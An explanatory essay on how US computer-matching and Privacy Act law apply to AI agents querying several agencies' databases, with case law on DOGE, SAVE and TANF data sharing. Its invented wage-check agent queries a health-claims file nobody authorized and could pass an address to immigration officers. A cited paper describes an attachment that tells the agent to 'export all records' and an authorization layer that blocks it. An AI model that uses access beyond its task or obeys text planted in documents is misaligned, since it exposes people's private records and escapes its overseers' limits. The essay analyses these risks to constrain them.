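# Purpose limitation for AI agents with broad access to government databases, and what computer-matching law offers

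## Background on computer matching, the Privacy Act and AI agents

Computer matching is the electronic comparison of two or more sets of personal records, usually to find people who appear in more than one. For example, a government can compare its list of welfare recipients with a payroll to look for people who did not report their wages. Federal agencies in the United States have done this since the 1970s. The basic rules come from the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 (the Computer Matching Act), which amended it. Both statutes are based on purpose limitation, the rule that an agency may not use data collected for one stated purpose in a way that is incompatible with it.

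Running such a comparison used to take programmers and officials at two agencies. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database connection. If it has credentials for both files, it can run the comparison by itself. How much of the 1988 law carries over to comparisons run this way is an open question.

### The Privacy Act and Project Match

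The Privacy Act covers records that federal agencies keep about citizens and permanent residents. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a study for the Congressional Research Service, sets out the Privacy Act's two key definitions. A record is any item or grouping of information about an individual that an agency maintains and that carries the person's name or another identifier, such as a number, a fingerprint or a photograph. A system of records is a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by that name or identifier. A file of letters that staff look up only by date is therefore not a system of records, even if every letter bears a name.

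An agency generally may not disclose a record without the written consent of the person it concerns. *Access to Agency Data and Information Technology* (Jaikaran, Fiorentino and colleagues, 2025) explains that agencies must also publish a notice describing each system of records. The consent rule has twelve exceptions, and the one that made matching possible is the "routine use" exception, which allows disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. Each agency drafts its own routine uses, and once it has published them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, it can make those disclosures without consent.

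Project Match strained this design within three years. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, wanted to find federal employees who were illegally receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash welfare program. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology until 1995, dates Califano's announcement to November 1977. The announcement must have come earlier, because *Project Match* (Jacobson, 1977), a memo from the executive director of the Civil Service Commission, was already briefing the government's personnel directors on 23 September.

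The department compared tapes of federal payrolls with tapes of welfare rolls from 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia. The District alone produced over 1,700 raw hits, or results nobody had yet checked. Jacobson warned that many of these people would prove to be entitled to their benefits, and that agencies had to review the names before revealing or acting on any of them. A pilot run among the department's own 6,000 Washington employees supported his warning. Time magazine reported that of 216 raw hits, 77 people were wholly ineligible and 39 were receiving too much, which leaves 100 in neither group. The full comparison covered 1.8 million civilian employees and had produced 26,334 hits when Time wrote about it. By March 1978, according to OTA, the project had identified 7,100 employees as possibly ineligible and generated more information than officials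 could follow up.

Lawyers had meanwhile been arguing about whether the project was legal. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that the government had plainly not collected personnel data to detect welfare abuse, and that at this early stage nothing made it probable that any particular employee had broken the law. The Commission and the Defense Department both withheld their tapes for a time, then agreed to release them. The Commission reasoned that Califano's department could get the data under the Freedom of Information Act anyway, and Defense justified its transfer as a new routine use. OTA reprinted a table listing ten kinds of disclosure involved in the project, with a legal justification for each. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the Privacy Act, told a member of Congress that compatibility of purpose was "ultimately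 largely a matter of judgment".

So the first large federal match went ahead even though the Privacy Act generally prohibited disclosure without consent. A decade later, in 1988, a House committee wrote that it knew of no match that the Act's disclosure limits had prevented, according to Ortiz.

### From the 1986 report to the 1988 Act

OTA's 1986 report, *Federal Government Information Technology*, concluded that agencies' use of new electronic technologies had "eroded the protections" of the Privacy Act. When Congress passed the Act, most federal record systems were on paper, and agencies used computers mainly to store and retrieve information. The Act let people see and correct their own records, and it relied on them to notice misuse. That can work when an official pulls one person's file and the person is affected as a result, but a computer match goes through everyone's file. OTA described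 matches as "mass or class investigations", aimed at a category of people rather than at individuals someone had reason to suspect, and agencies could run them without the subjects' knowledge. People whose records produced no hit had no occasion to exercise their rights.

The practice was also growing fast, with the yearly number of matches nearly tripling from 1980 to 1984. Agencies told OTA of 110 matching programs and 553 separate matches between 1980 and April 1985, involving files with more than 2 billion records. OTA could get full figures for only a fifth of the matches, covering the records compared, the hits produced and the hits verified. Where the figures existed, the share of hits that verification confirmed ranged from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, so a raw hit meant little unless one knew which match it came from.

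These totals are probably rough because they are based on agencies' own reports. GAO's *Privacy Act Implementation*, a 1986 review by Congress's audit office, found that five of the six agencies it examined closely had given OMB inaccurate data on the extent of their matching. Six of the 26 matching programs in that review did not follow OMB's guidance.

OMB's 1979 guidance told agencies that, before a match, they should weigh its costs and benefits, including harm to individuals, and report the plan to OMB and both houses of Congress. A 1982 revision replaced the reports with a notice in the Federal Register, and a House committee complained that OMB had weakened the rules. The revision also introduced a lasting safeguard, a written agreement between the two agencies setting the conditions on which one could use the other's data. Congress, meanwhile, was both encouraging matching and considering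 how to regulate it. In 1984 it ordered states to check wage and income data for several benefit programs, and in 1986 a bill to regulate matching was introduced in the Senate. The bill was reintroduced in 1987, the House passed its own version in August 1988, and the Computer Matching Act became law on 18 October 1988.

The Act kept matching legal but set procedures for it. Before two agencies run a matching program (roughly, a computerized comparison of records to decide benefit eligibility, recover benefit debts or check federal personnel and payroll files), they must sign a matching agreement, and each agency's data integrity board, a panel of senior officials, must approve it. The agencies must also analyze the program's costs and benefits, tell people that their information may be matched, and report on their matching. Before they deny or cut anyone's benefit, they must verify the match's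 results and give that person a chance to contest the finding. The Act does not itself authorize matching, so agencies must get that authority from another law.

### How an agent queries a database

An AI agent reaches a database through a tool, a small program that accepts a query, runs it under the agent's credentials and returns the resulting rows as text. The agent starts with a task in ordinary language and, usually, a description of the tables it can reach. The model writes a query, often in SQL, the standard language for databases. The returned rows go into the agent's context, the working text that the model reads before it produces anything more. The model then uses them to write its next query. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished or hits a limit set by its operators.

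In the wage-check example, an invented case, a benefits agency pays 100,000 people. Its staff tell an AI agent to find recipients with unreported wages. The agent's credentials give it access to the agency's own benefit rolls and to three databases held by other agencies: a wage file, a tax-address file and a health-claims file.

The agent's first two queries are easy to predict. It retrieves the recipients' Social Security numbers and declared income, then looks up those numbers in the wage file. Its later queries depend on what it finds. If one recipient's number appears in the wage file under a different surname, the cause could be a marriage, a typing error or a stolen number. The tax-address file might settle it, so the agent looks there. Another recipient might have wages for a month in which she told the agency she was too ill to work. The health-claims file would show whether she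 was in hospital. A conscientious investigator would want to know, and the agent has the credentials, so it may well look there too. Nobody wrote that query beforehand, and quite possibly nobody thought of it when the credentials were issued. The woman's benefits, wages and medical claims are now together in one working text. If the agent were given the same task tomorrow, it might take a different route.

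Before a tape match in the 1980s, as OTA describes it, agency staff checked whether the two files had the same format, and if not they reformatted the data or wrote software to handle the differences. They also chose the identifier, generally the Social Security number, sometimes with the first letters of the surname added. The record layout attached to Jacobson's memo lists the fields in each file. The payroll fields include number, date of birth, name, pay basis, salary and work schedule, and the welfare fields are number, address, case number, county and a code for payment or eligibility. If a doubtful case needed another fact, the computer could not retrieve it, so the staff who checked the hits by hand had to.

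Matching was also slow. Under the verification system that Congress required in 1984, states mailed magnetic tapes to the agency that held the data and waited for a tape of matches to come back. *Data Matching Testimony* (2022), from the anti-poverty policy group CLASP, reports that states found this cumbersome and the federal data often wrong or too late to use. But using tapes had the unintended effect that someone at the agency holding the data had to release it, and in 1977 two agencies at first refused. With standing credentials, an official makes that decision when granting the credentials, before anyone knows what the agent will ask for.

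An AI agent changes who composes the query and when, which a network connection alone does not do. OTA expected direct links between computers to become more common as costs fell, and a program on a live link can run the same fixed query every night for years. Ortiz describes a wage match between the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Health and Human Services that was in force from July 2021 to January 2023. HUD supplied the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of people in certain rental assistance programs, and received listed fields from a new-hire file, a quarterly wage file and an unemployment insurance file. The fields, files and dates were as fixed as they had been on Jacobson's form.

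### Where agencies stand in 2026

Federal use of AI is growing quickly, but the headline counts give little information about agents. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 uses in the government's 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year before, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. That figure covers chatbots, predictive models and other kinds of AI, and includes both pilots and systems in daily service. The federal technology news site FedScoop found that most of the listed uses were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases.

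The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has one agent project of each kind. The pilot concerns possible identity theft and fraud. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports how Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's return integrity work, described it in November. Machine-learning models already flag anomalies in tax returns, and the IRS compares the flagged returns with other data to judge the risk. The agent would then read what the taxpayer sends in reply, summarize it, build a case and hand the file to an employee "at the point where it's really ready to make a decision". Clifford said people would still make the judgments, and he gave no date for deployment.

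The IRS deployment is a year older. *IRS deploys AI agents* (Axios, 2025) describes a rollout of Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, in the Office of Chief Counsel, the Taxpayer Advocate and the Office of Appeals. The details came from a Salesforce executive, so they are the vendor's own account. The Department of Health and Human Services was only planning a pilot of tools beyond chatbots in June, according to *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026).

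None of these accounts describes an agent that composes its own queries across several agencies' files, so the wage-check agent goes a step or two beyond what agencies have announced. Much of the pressure to take those steps comes from staffing. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its headcount has barely changed this year despite over 4,000 hires. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency's risk assessments have not kept up with its hundreds of AI uses, some of which have not been assessed yet.

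Rudolf Rojas, a security official at the Agriculture Department, went further in October and called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the staff for it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes him as wanting tools that "do the work, and then report back to us". He said agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and should run alone only where the agency has analyzed its networks and manages the risk well. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop. The disagreement matters for the 1988 duties because several of them depend on an agency having staff to check what the computer finds. Project Match did not have enough staff to check its 7,100 names.

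There is also pressure to share more data. Clifford told his audience that the IRS faces "legislative and regulatory constraints about us sharing data across agencies", and that modern interfaces and AI could allow the sharing to be done "in a very safe way". He said he would love to see that breakthrough.

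## What a purpose is and when a new use is compatible with it

Purpose limitation is one source of the constraints on data sharing that Clifford described. It requires an agency to state its purpose when it collects data and to keep later uses compatible with that purpose. European data protection regulators divided the rule into the same two duties in their 2013 *Opinion on purpose limitation*.

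The Privacy Act contains both duties. When an agency asks someone for information, it must tell them its main purpose and the routine uses, either on the form or on a separate sheet. It must also keep those routine uses compatible with the purpose for which it collected the information. An agency that fails the first duty may be unable to rely on a routine use. In Covert v. Harrington (1989), a federal appeals court held that the Department of Energy could not rely on a routine use that it had left off its forms.

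### Purpose, task, instruction, role and legal authority

A purpose is the end for which an agency collects or uses data. People often confuse it with other things that shape what an agent does.

The wage-check agent's task is to find recipients with unreported wages, and the purpose of that task is to pay people the amount they are entitled to. A researcher studying low-paid work could run the same SQL query, and so could an immigration officer looking for people who work without a permit. Nobody can reliably infer the purpose from the query, so someone has to declare it.

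An instruction is what the staff type, and it can conflict with the purpose. If a supervisor tells the agent to look up her ex-husband's wages, the agent has a clear instruction but no legitimate purpose. Text inside a document can also look like an instruction. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a control layer that narrows an agent's permissions to fit each request and accepts only an authenticated user's own message as a source of authority. In one example, a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains the words "export all records", and the layer would hide or block the export.

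A role is a position that carries permissions, such as benefits investigator. An agent in that role might check wages on Monday and prepare statistics on Tuesday with the same credentials. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is permitted to both read and export records because its organization needs both for some of its work. A user who asks only to see this period's records has given no reason for a bulk export, but a check of the credentials alone would allow it.

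Legal authority is a law that allows or requires the agency to act. Congress's 1984 order to check wage data gives states a legal basis for looking in a wage file, but it does not by itself let them look in a health-claims file. Legal authority is also distinct from compatibility of purpose. A new use may be compatible with the old one and still lack a statute that permits it, and Congress can order a disclosure that has nothing to do with why the agency collected the data.

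### Three tests of compatibility

The Privacy Act does not define "compatible," so courts have had to decide how close the two purposes must be. The leading case is Britt v. Naval Investigative Service (1989). Navy investigators had given the file from a criminal inquiry into a Marine Corps reservist to his civilian employer, the Immigration and Naturalization Service. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reason for collecting that particular file and the reason for disclosing it. It found that a criminal inquiry and an employer's interest in its worker's integrity did not converge enough.

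The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach the same year, in Swenson v. U.S. Postal Service. The D.C. Circuit was more doubtful of that approach in 1993, in a case about records that a postal union had requested. It noted that in ordinary speech two things are compatible if they can exist together without conflict. On that reading, a disclosure might be compatible as long as it did not frustrate the purpose of the collection. But in 2017 the same court quoted Britt's wording in Ames v. Department of Homeland Security.

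A federal trial judge in Washington applied the stricter test in June 2026. The case concerned SAVE, a Homeland Security service that other agencies use to check people's citizenship or immigration status. In 2025 the department expanded SAVE to search Social Security records and to let states check voters in bulk (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Although Homeland Security and Social Security had both published notices of the new use, the judge ruled against them because Social Security had collected the data to decide on benefits and work authorization, and checking voter rolls was a different purpose. Under this reading, an agency cannot make a use compatible just by publishing it. The Supreme Court put the judgment on hold in September because of another statute, discussed below.

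The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader test. Article 5(1)(b) requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. It treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. For other new uses, Article 6(4) lists factors that the organization must consider:

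- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, particularly the relationship between the person and the organization
- the nature of the data, particularly sensitive kinds such as health data and criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The link between purposes is nearly the whole of the American test but only one factor in the Article 6(4) assessment. Even so, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the EU test in similar terms in a 2022 case about the Hungarian telecom company Digi, requiring a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes. An organization can skip the assessment if the person consents to the new use, or if a law requires that use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests.

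Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy rather than a law. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes any movement of personal information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. When a hospital bills an insurer, for example, the hospital is the sender, the insurer is the recipient, and the patient is the subject. The information is a diagnosis with dates, and the transmission principle is that the insurer keeps it confidential and uses it to pay the bill.

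If the wage-check agent reads that claim, the recipient and the transmission principle both change. Nissenbaum would presume that this breaches an established norm. She would then consider whether the new flow serves the ends of health care better than the old one, along with wider values such as fairness and freedom. Her theory therefore allows existing practice to change, but whoever wants to change it must justify doing so.

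### An address that immigration officers want

Suppose the wage-check agent finds one Social Security number under two surnames. It opens the tax-address file, which shows that both names belong to the same woman and gives her current address. According to her benefit record, her permission to stay in the country has lapsed, and immigration officers are looking for her at an old address.

The agent has already read the address to identify whose wages these are. Sending the address to the immigration officers would be a separate act. Jaikaran and colleagues note that tax data carries extra restrictions under its own statute. Those restrictions might well determine the outcome of a real case, but setting them aside makes the tests easier to compare.

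The Privacy Act may not protect her, because it covers only citizens and permanent residents. If she is a permanent resident facing deportation, the Act applies. The tax agency would then need a published routine use that covers benefit checks before the benefits agency could read the address. That routine use has a fair chance of passing the Britt test, since both agencies are trying to establish a person's income. Sending the address on for use in deportation would almost certainly fail, because collecting taxes and deporting people have very little in common. It might fail even the looser 1993 reading, because the disclosure would frustrate the purpose of the collection if immigrants stopped filing returns for fear of deportation.

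If the agency were European, most of the GDPR factors would weigh against sending the address. The link between the purposes is weak, the law compelled her to give the information, and she could be detained. Encrypting the data or replacing her name with a code would not help much, because the officers need to know who she is and where she lives. Reading the address to avoid attributing someone else's wages to her is much easier to defend, particularly if an official checks the result.

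Contextual integrity also counts against sending it, since the recipient and the transmission principle both change. But it also raises a doubt about reading the address that the routine-use test can miss, because the address has already moved from a tax office to a benefits office. A published notice may make that move lawful, but Nissenbaum would ask whether it fits the norms under which people file their returns.

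All three tests therefore favor letting the agent use the address but not pass it on. They differ most in whom they protect. The GDPR and contextual integrity apply regardless of citizenship, but the Privacy Act leaves out many of the people immigration officers are most likely to be looking for.

A U.S. court decided a similar case mainly on legal authority. Twenty-two states sued to stop the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from giving Medicaid data to immigration officers. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let the department share addresses and other basic details of people unlawfully in the country. Chhabria relied on a statute under which agencies "shall" make information about the identity and location of noncitizens available to Homeland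 Security, and he noted that the Privacy Act has an exception for law enforcement. That part of the ruling did not depend on whether deportation was compatible with running a health insurance program.

That statute applies when the government makes a request to the head of the agency that holds the records. It does not require a wage-checking agent to volunteer an address it happened to see, so an agency that lets its agent send such tips does so by choice.

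The government can also argue that sharing information between departments is internal use. The U.S. Solicitor General's *DHS v League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026) describes SAVE's use of Social Security records as an exercise of the federal government's authority to "internally use" its data. This is hard to reconcile with the Privacy Act, whose consent rule expressly covers disclosure to another agency. If the whole government counted as a single recipient, the rule would restrict little of the sharing between agencies.

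### The generality problem

All of these tests need a statement of purpose to work from, and an agency can write that statement broadly or narrowly. This leads to an objection to using purpose as a limit on agents at all:

1. Under a purpose rule, an agent may run a query only if the query serves the stated purpose or a compatible one.
2. If the purpose is as broad as "prevent fraud", nearly any query about a recipient serves it. Hospital dates could expose a false claim of illness, and an address could reveal an undeclared partner.
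3. If the purpose is as narrow as a single query, the agent cannot plan, because it writes each query in response to the last result.
4. So a purpose rule either stops almost nothing or stops the agent from working.

Project Match's purpose, detecting welfare abuse, was about as broad, but its fixed record layouts limited the data it could use. An agent with access to four databases has no such limit.

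The argument fails if some level between the extremes is usable. In their 2013 opinion, the European regulators gave a sensible test for finding one: people should be able to tell from the purpose what processing it includes. They considered phrases such as "marketing purposes" and "IT-security purposes" usually too vague. The test rules out "prevent fraud" but leaves several levels to choose from.

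One option is to define the purpose as the benefit program. Federal law already restricts some state-held data to the "valid administrative needs" of the program receiving it. Such a limit would keep the woman's address away from immigration officers, but it would protect the health-claims file less. If the program excuses sick people from work, its staff can say they need to know who was really sick, and the agent could go through everyone's hospital records.

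A purpose could be defined more narrowly as the decision the agency has to make. The purpose might then be "decide whether this person earned more in March than she declared". The agent could still follow up surprises. If one number appears under two surnames, it could check the address file, because the agency cannot decide until it knows whose wages they are. It could not look for a hospital stay, because being ill does not change what she earned that month. Whether she lied about being ill is a separate decision, which the agency could approve with its own list of files. The weakness of this definition is that someone has to judge what bears on a decision, and a clever agent or official can argue that almost anything does.

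A list of permitted data avoids that judgment. Chhabria found the rest of the Medicaid policy "totally unclear" about what else HHS would share and why, so he wrote limits himself. The department could share the plaintiff states' data with immigration officers only if it came from Medicaid, concerned only people unlawfully in the country, and consisted of citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If the department could not separate these data from the rest, it could not share them. A computer could check most of this. But someone must write the list before the work begins, so an agent that needs an unlisted field has to stop and ask. A list of fields also does not limit how the recipient uses them, which is why Chhabria restricted use as well.

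Zhu and Wang set permissions as the work proceeds. Their system turns each request into short-lived certificates that can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. For a request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, the system issues two certificates, the second only after the user has picked a record. A wage check could work the same way, with one certificate for the wage file and another for the addresses of people whose surnames do not match.

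Their results suggest that the generality problem shrinks but does not go away. With reference certificates, their combined measure of exposure to unneeded tools and unsafe actions fell from 1 to 0. In end-to-end trials with language models, the full system completed no unsafe actions. It still accepted authority beyond what was safe at rates of 9 to 27 percent, but always as drafts that it did not execute. A tighter procedure removed these too, but the system then did substantially less useful work. Zhu and Wang identify the precision of the certificates as the main remaining bottleneck, which is again the problem of choosing how much a purpose should cover. The tasks were synthetic, so the rates may differ in a real benefits office.

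The decision level seems to suit an agent that investigates best, provided the agency attaches a list of permitted files to each decision. The agent can then plan freely, and a reviewer has something definite to check. Database researchers have a related idea of arranging purposes in trees from general to specific, but someone still has to choose the level.

### The 2026 dispute over aid records

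In 2026, two federal courts considered a purpose almost as broad as "prevent fraud." The records at issue come from Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced the welfare program whose rolls Project Match had searched for federal employees. States run TANF and send HHS reports on recipients and others in their households, including Social Security numbers, income, marital status and immigration status. In an average month of fiscal year 2024, about 1.5 million children and 569,600 adults received cash aid.

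On 23 June HHS published a notice that enlarged this system of records and added routine use number 10, which allows disclosure to agencies and other entities that help with "program integrity reviews or projects". The notice gives Homeland Security as an example. Three nonprofits, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sued in Brooklyn on 3 August. Their complaint, EPIC's *Make the Road States v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), describes the permitted uses as "unspecified and potentially boundless". Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued in Washington the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families* (2026), these plaintiffs later added Homeland Security as a defendant and challenged a data transfer from September 2025.

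Much of the nonprofits' case concerns HHS's legal authority. EPIC and its co-plaintiffs argue that Congress deliberately gave the department a small role in TANF. They say it may check that state plans contain what the law requires, penalize states for certain failures, and collect data for annual reports to Congress, but that no statute lets it conduct general "program integrity reviews". If they are right, the new routine use lacks legal authority and also departs from the reason for collecting the data, which was largely to report on how the program was working.

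At a hearing on 19 August, the government's lawyers based their answer on an audit-law provision that lets agencies arrange additional audits "necessary to carry out" their responsibilities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Make the Road States v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). Judge Eric Komitee then ordered the lawyers to specify, in a short letter, which responsibilities the new routine use served. He was right to ask, because "program integrity" sets a real limit only if it refers to a specific job.

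Komitee refused on 3 September to block the sharing. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that he did so because the nonprofits had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. A plaintiff must show this to get a preliminary injunction, however strong the rest of the case. So the ruling does not establish that "program integrity" is a compatible purpose or a specific enough one. The states lost their own motion for an injunction in Washington on 28 September, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *TANF Data Sharing Threat* (2026).

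Three days before that, the U.S. Supreme Court had put the SAVE judgment on hold. It relied on a 1996 law that bars government bodies from restricting the exchange of citizenship or immigration-status information with Homeland Security, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority thought this law probably overrides the Privacy Act's limits on such information. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies, but that here Congress's own statutes restrict the disclosure. The majority called that distinction illusory.

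The order is a prediction of how the appeal will end, so it does not finally settle the law. If the prediction is right, the compatibility test will no longer protect the immigration-status field in the TANF records from Homeland Security. The test should still apply to a recipient's income and marital status, which are not information about immigration status. Social Security numbers are not immigration information either, but whether the test protects them is less clear. The expanded SAVE sends them to Homeland Security along with the person's citizenship status, and the Court's order lets that continue.

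## Whether broad access is itself a disclosure

The compatibility test applies only when an agency discloses a record, so a lot depends on what counts as disclosing one. The wage-check agent can reach a health-claims file as soon as its credentials work. Suppose it finishes the job without ever opening that file. To decide whether anyone has disclosed the claims in it, one has to separate four things that are easy to run together:

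- holding a credential, such as an account or a digital key
- being able to read a record, because the credential works and covers it
- reading the record
- passing on the record or what it contains

The Privacy Act forbids an agency to disclose a record without consent "by any means of communication to any person, or to another agency". It does not define disclosure, so Judge Denise Cote of the federal trial court in Manhattan turned to agencies' own definitions in a June 2025 opinion (reproduced on FindLaw). OMB wrote in 1975 that disclosure could be a transfer of a record or "the granting of access to a record". The Social Security Administration's regulation covers making a record available to another party. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, defines disclosure as "providing personal review of a record" or a copy of it. Cote read OPM's definition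 to include access that nobody uses, though it could also be read to require that somebody actually look at the record.

She interprets the Act as applying as soon as someone can read the record. Her strongest support is OMB's wording, because an agency grants access before anyone uses it.

### Need, safeguards and contractors

A disclosure is lawful if an exception covers it. One exception, section 552a(b)(1), allows the agency that maintains a record to disclose it to its own officers and employees if they need it to do their duties. Courts ask whether the official examined the record as part of an assigned duty and whether that duty required it. The Senate committee that wrote the provision expected ordinary employees to enforce it. If someone with no evident need asked for a person's record, the employee was to refuse or ask what it was for.

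It can be hard to tell whose employee someone is. In Judicial Watch v. Department of Energy (2005), the D.C. Circuit looked at what work a person does, where, and under whose supervision. The agency that pays the person is not necessarily the employer for this purpose.

Section 552a(e)(10) separately requires an agency to set up "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" against anticipated threats to its records that could seriously harm the people in them. This duty applies even before any disclosure, so it covers an agency's decision about what a credential should cover. Federal security standards include the principle of least privilege, which limits each user to the access the job requires.

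Under section 552a(m), an agency that hires a company to operate a system of records on its behalf must make the Act's requirements apply to that system. The contractor and its staff also count as agency employees for the Act's criminal penalties. The section does not make them employees for the need-to-know exception, so agencies commonly publish a routine use that allows disclosure to contractors.

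### The ruling on federal personnel records

The fullest test of these rules concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump set it up on 20 January 2025 to modernize government software, but it soon turned to cutting spending. On the evening of 20 January, OPM's leaders began demanding access to its databases for people working on DOGE's agenda. An OPM audit listed twenty people who received access by 6 March, including three senior OPM officials. The group could reach at least fourteen systems, most of which held personal data such as Social Security numbers, bank details and health information. Together, the systems covered tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers and their relatives.

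Nearly all of the DOGE staff got administrative access, the most powerful kind. Depending on the system, it can let a user change or delete data, give other people access, and erase the logs. OPM produced training records for seven of the staff, four of whom had not finished its mandatory security training when they got access. It produced no training records for ten others.

Unions and individual workers sued in February 2025. The government replied that OPM had disclosed records only to the four people who, according to the audit, had logged in. Cote held that OPM had disclosed the records to everyone who received access. She also pointed out that login records do not show who has seen the data. OPM's career staff had extracted the names and addresses for a new government-wide email system from two databases, so the system's contact person had apparently never logged in to either one.

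The government's point about logins also weakened its argument on need, because Cote treated the fact that most of these people never logged in as strong evidence that they had not needed access. The acting director had written in the January access request that OPM was not yet planning any changes but "might need to move quickly" if that changed. OPM's chief information officer testified that the staff "may have" a need to use their permissions. Cote ruled that a possible future need is not a need under the exception. Waiting would have caused little delay, since the same official testified that OPM could grant an urgent request within minutes.

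In June 2025 Cote only predicted who would win, because the workers had asked for a preliminary injunction. She decided the question on 20 October 2026 by summary judgment, which resolves a claim without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that Cote found violations of both the disclosure rule and the duty to safeguard records. Trujillo is one of the workers' lawyers, but the press accounts agree. The workers formally won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. The Privacy Act itself offers only money for an improper disclosure, and money would not stop the access.

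The government had mainly justified the access as necessary for modernization. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), Cote found that it never explained why this effort needed personal data when earlier ones had not. Her 2025 opinion describes an expert witness who had helped modernize systems at two departments without ever getting access to the personal data in them. The developers tested their changes without real data, and a few authorized administrators handled any request for confidential information. Cote also found nothing in the record to show that modernization had prompted OPM to grant the access. Modernization therefore did not require the records, and it was probably not why OPM opened them.

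By the same reasoning, an agency that cited "fraud detection" to justify an agent's credentials would still have to show why that work requires a particular file.

Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The government told her in July that no DOGE staff still had access and that OPM had found no evidence of anyone extracting or improperly sharing the plaintiffs' data. It therefore asked her to order no further relief, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Cote rejected the related argument that the case was moot. FedScoop quotes her as writing that the expiration of DOGE's temporary organization in July "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance of a repeat.

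The workers want OPM to delete any data that DOGE staff extracted. In an April motion, the digital rights group EFF, which represents them, also asked Cote to bar OPM from disclosing records to its own employees on the basis of a "need to be prepared" (EFF, 2026). That request matters most for AI agents, because preparedness is the obvious reason to give an agent credentials before anyone knows what it will look up.

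### Courts that ruled for the government

Other courts have let similar access go ahead, mostly without deciding whether it was a disclosure or whether DOGE needed it.

The Social Security case has gone back and forth the most. In April 2025 Ellen Hollander, a trial judge in Maryland, restricted DOGE's access to the agency's personal data. The full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, declined to suspend her order. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) quotes Judge Robert King's opinion that DOGE's access was unnecessary and exceeded that of "all but the few most experienced and trusted" employees. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the order, allowing DOGE to use the data while the appeal continued.

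In a January 2026 court filing, the government conceded that people working with DOGE might have gained improper access to Social Security records, as Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports. The Fourth Circuit still threw out Hollander's injunction on 10 April because the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The court based this finding on the record from when Hollander issued the injunction, nine months before the concession.

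The case then went back to Hollander, who opened discovery into whether DOGE had defied her orders. The government asked her to withdraw that decision, but she refused on 26 June (Hollander 2026, *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*). There is still no final ruling on whether DOGE needed the records.

A Fourth Circuit panel had gone further in 2025, in American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent. The majority compared the plaintiffs' injury to intrusion upon seclusion, the common-law claim against prying into someone's private affairs. It thought this claim protects people from "targeted snooping" rather than from disclosure as such. It also thought the Privacy Act's own remedies might plausibly rule out suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. This reasoning would make an unlawful disclosure much harder to challenge if nobody had looked for a particular person, though it does not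 redefine disclosure.

Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly granted the government summary judgment in the Treasury case on 5 March. She ruled that the unions had not identified a "final agency action", a completed decision with legal consequences. Cote had found such an action at OPM, where DOGE's engineers received access as a group and the requests left no room for further deliberation.

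The most useful ruling on need is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (2026), which decided for neither side. It concerns nearly 70 grants of access given to DOGE staff at the Labor Department and HHS. HHS's chief information officer testified that nobody had reviewed each person's need individually. The two departments argued that they had no reason to do individual reviews, because the duties set out for DOGE in Trump's executive orders made the need apparent.

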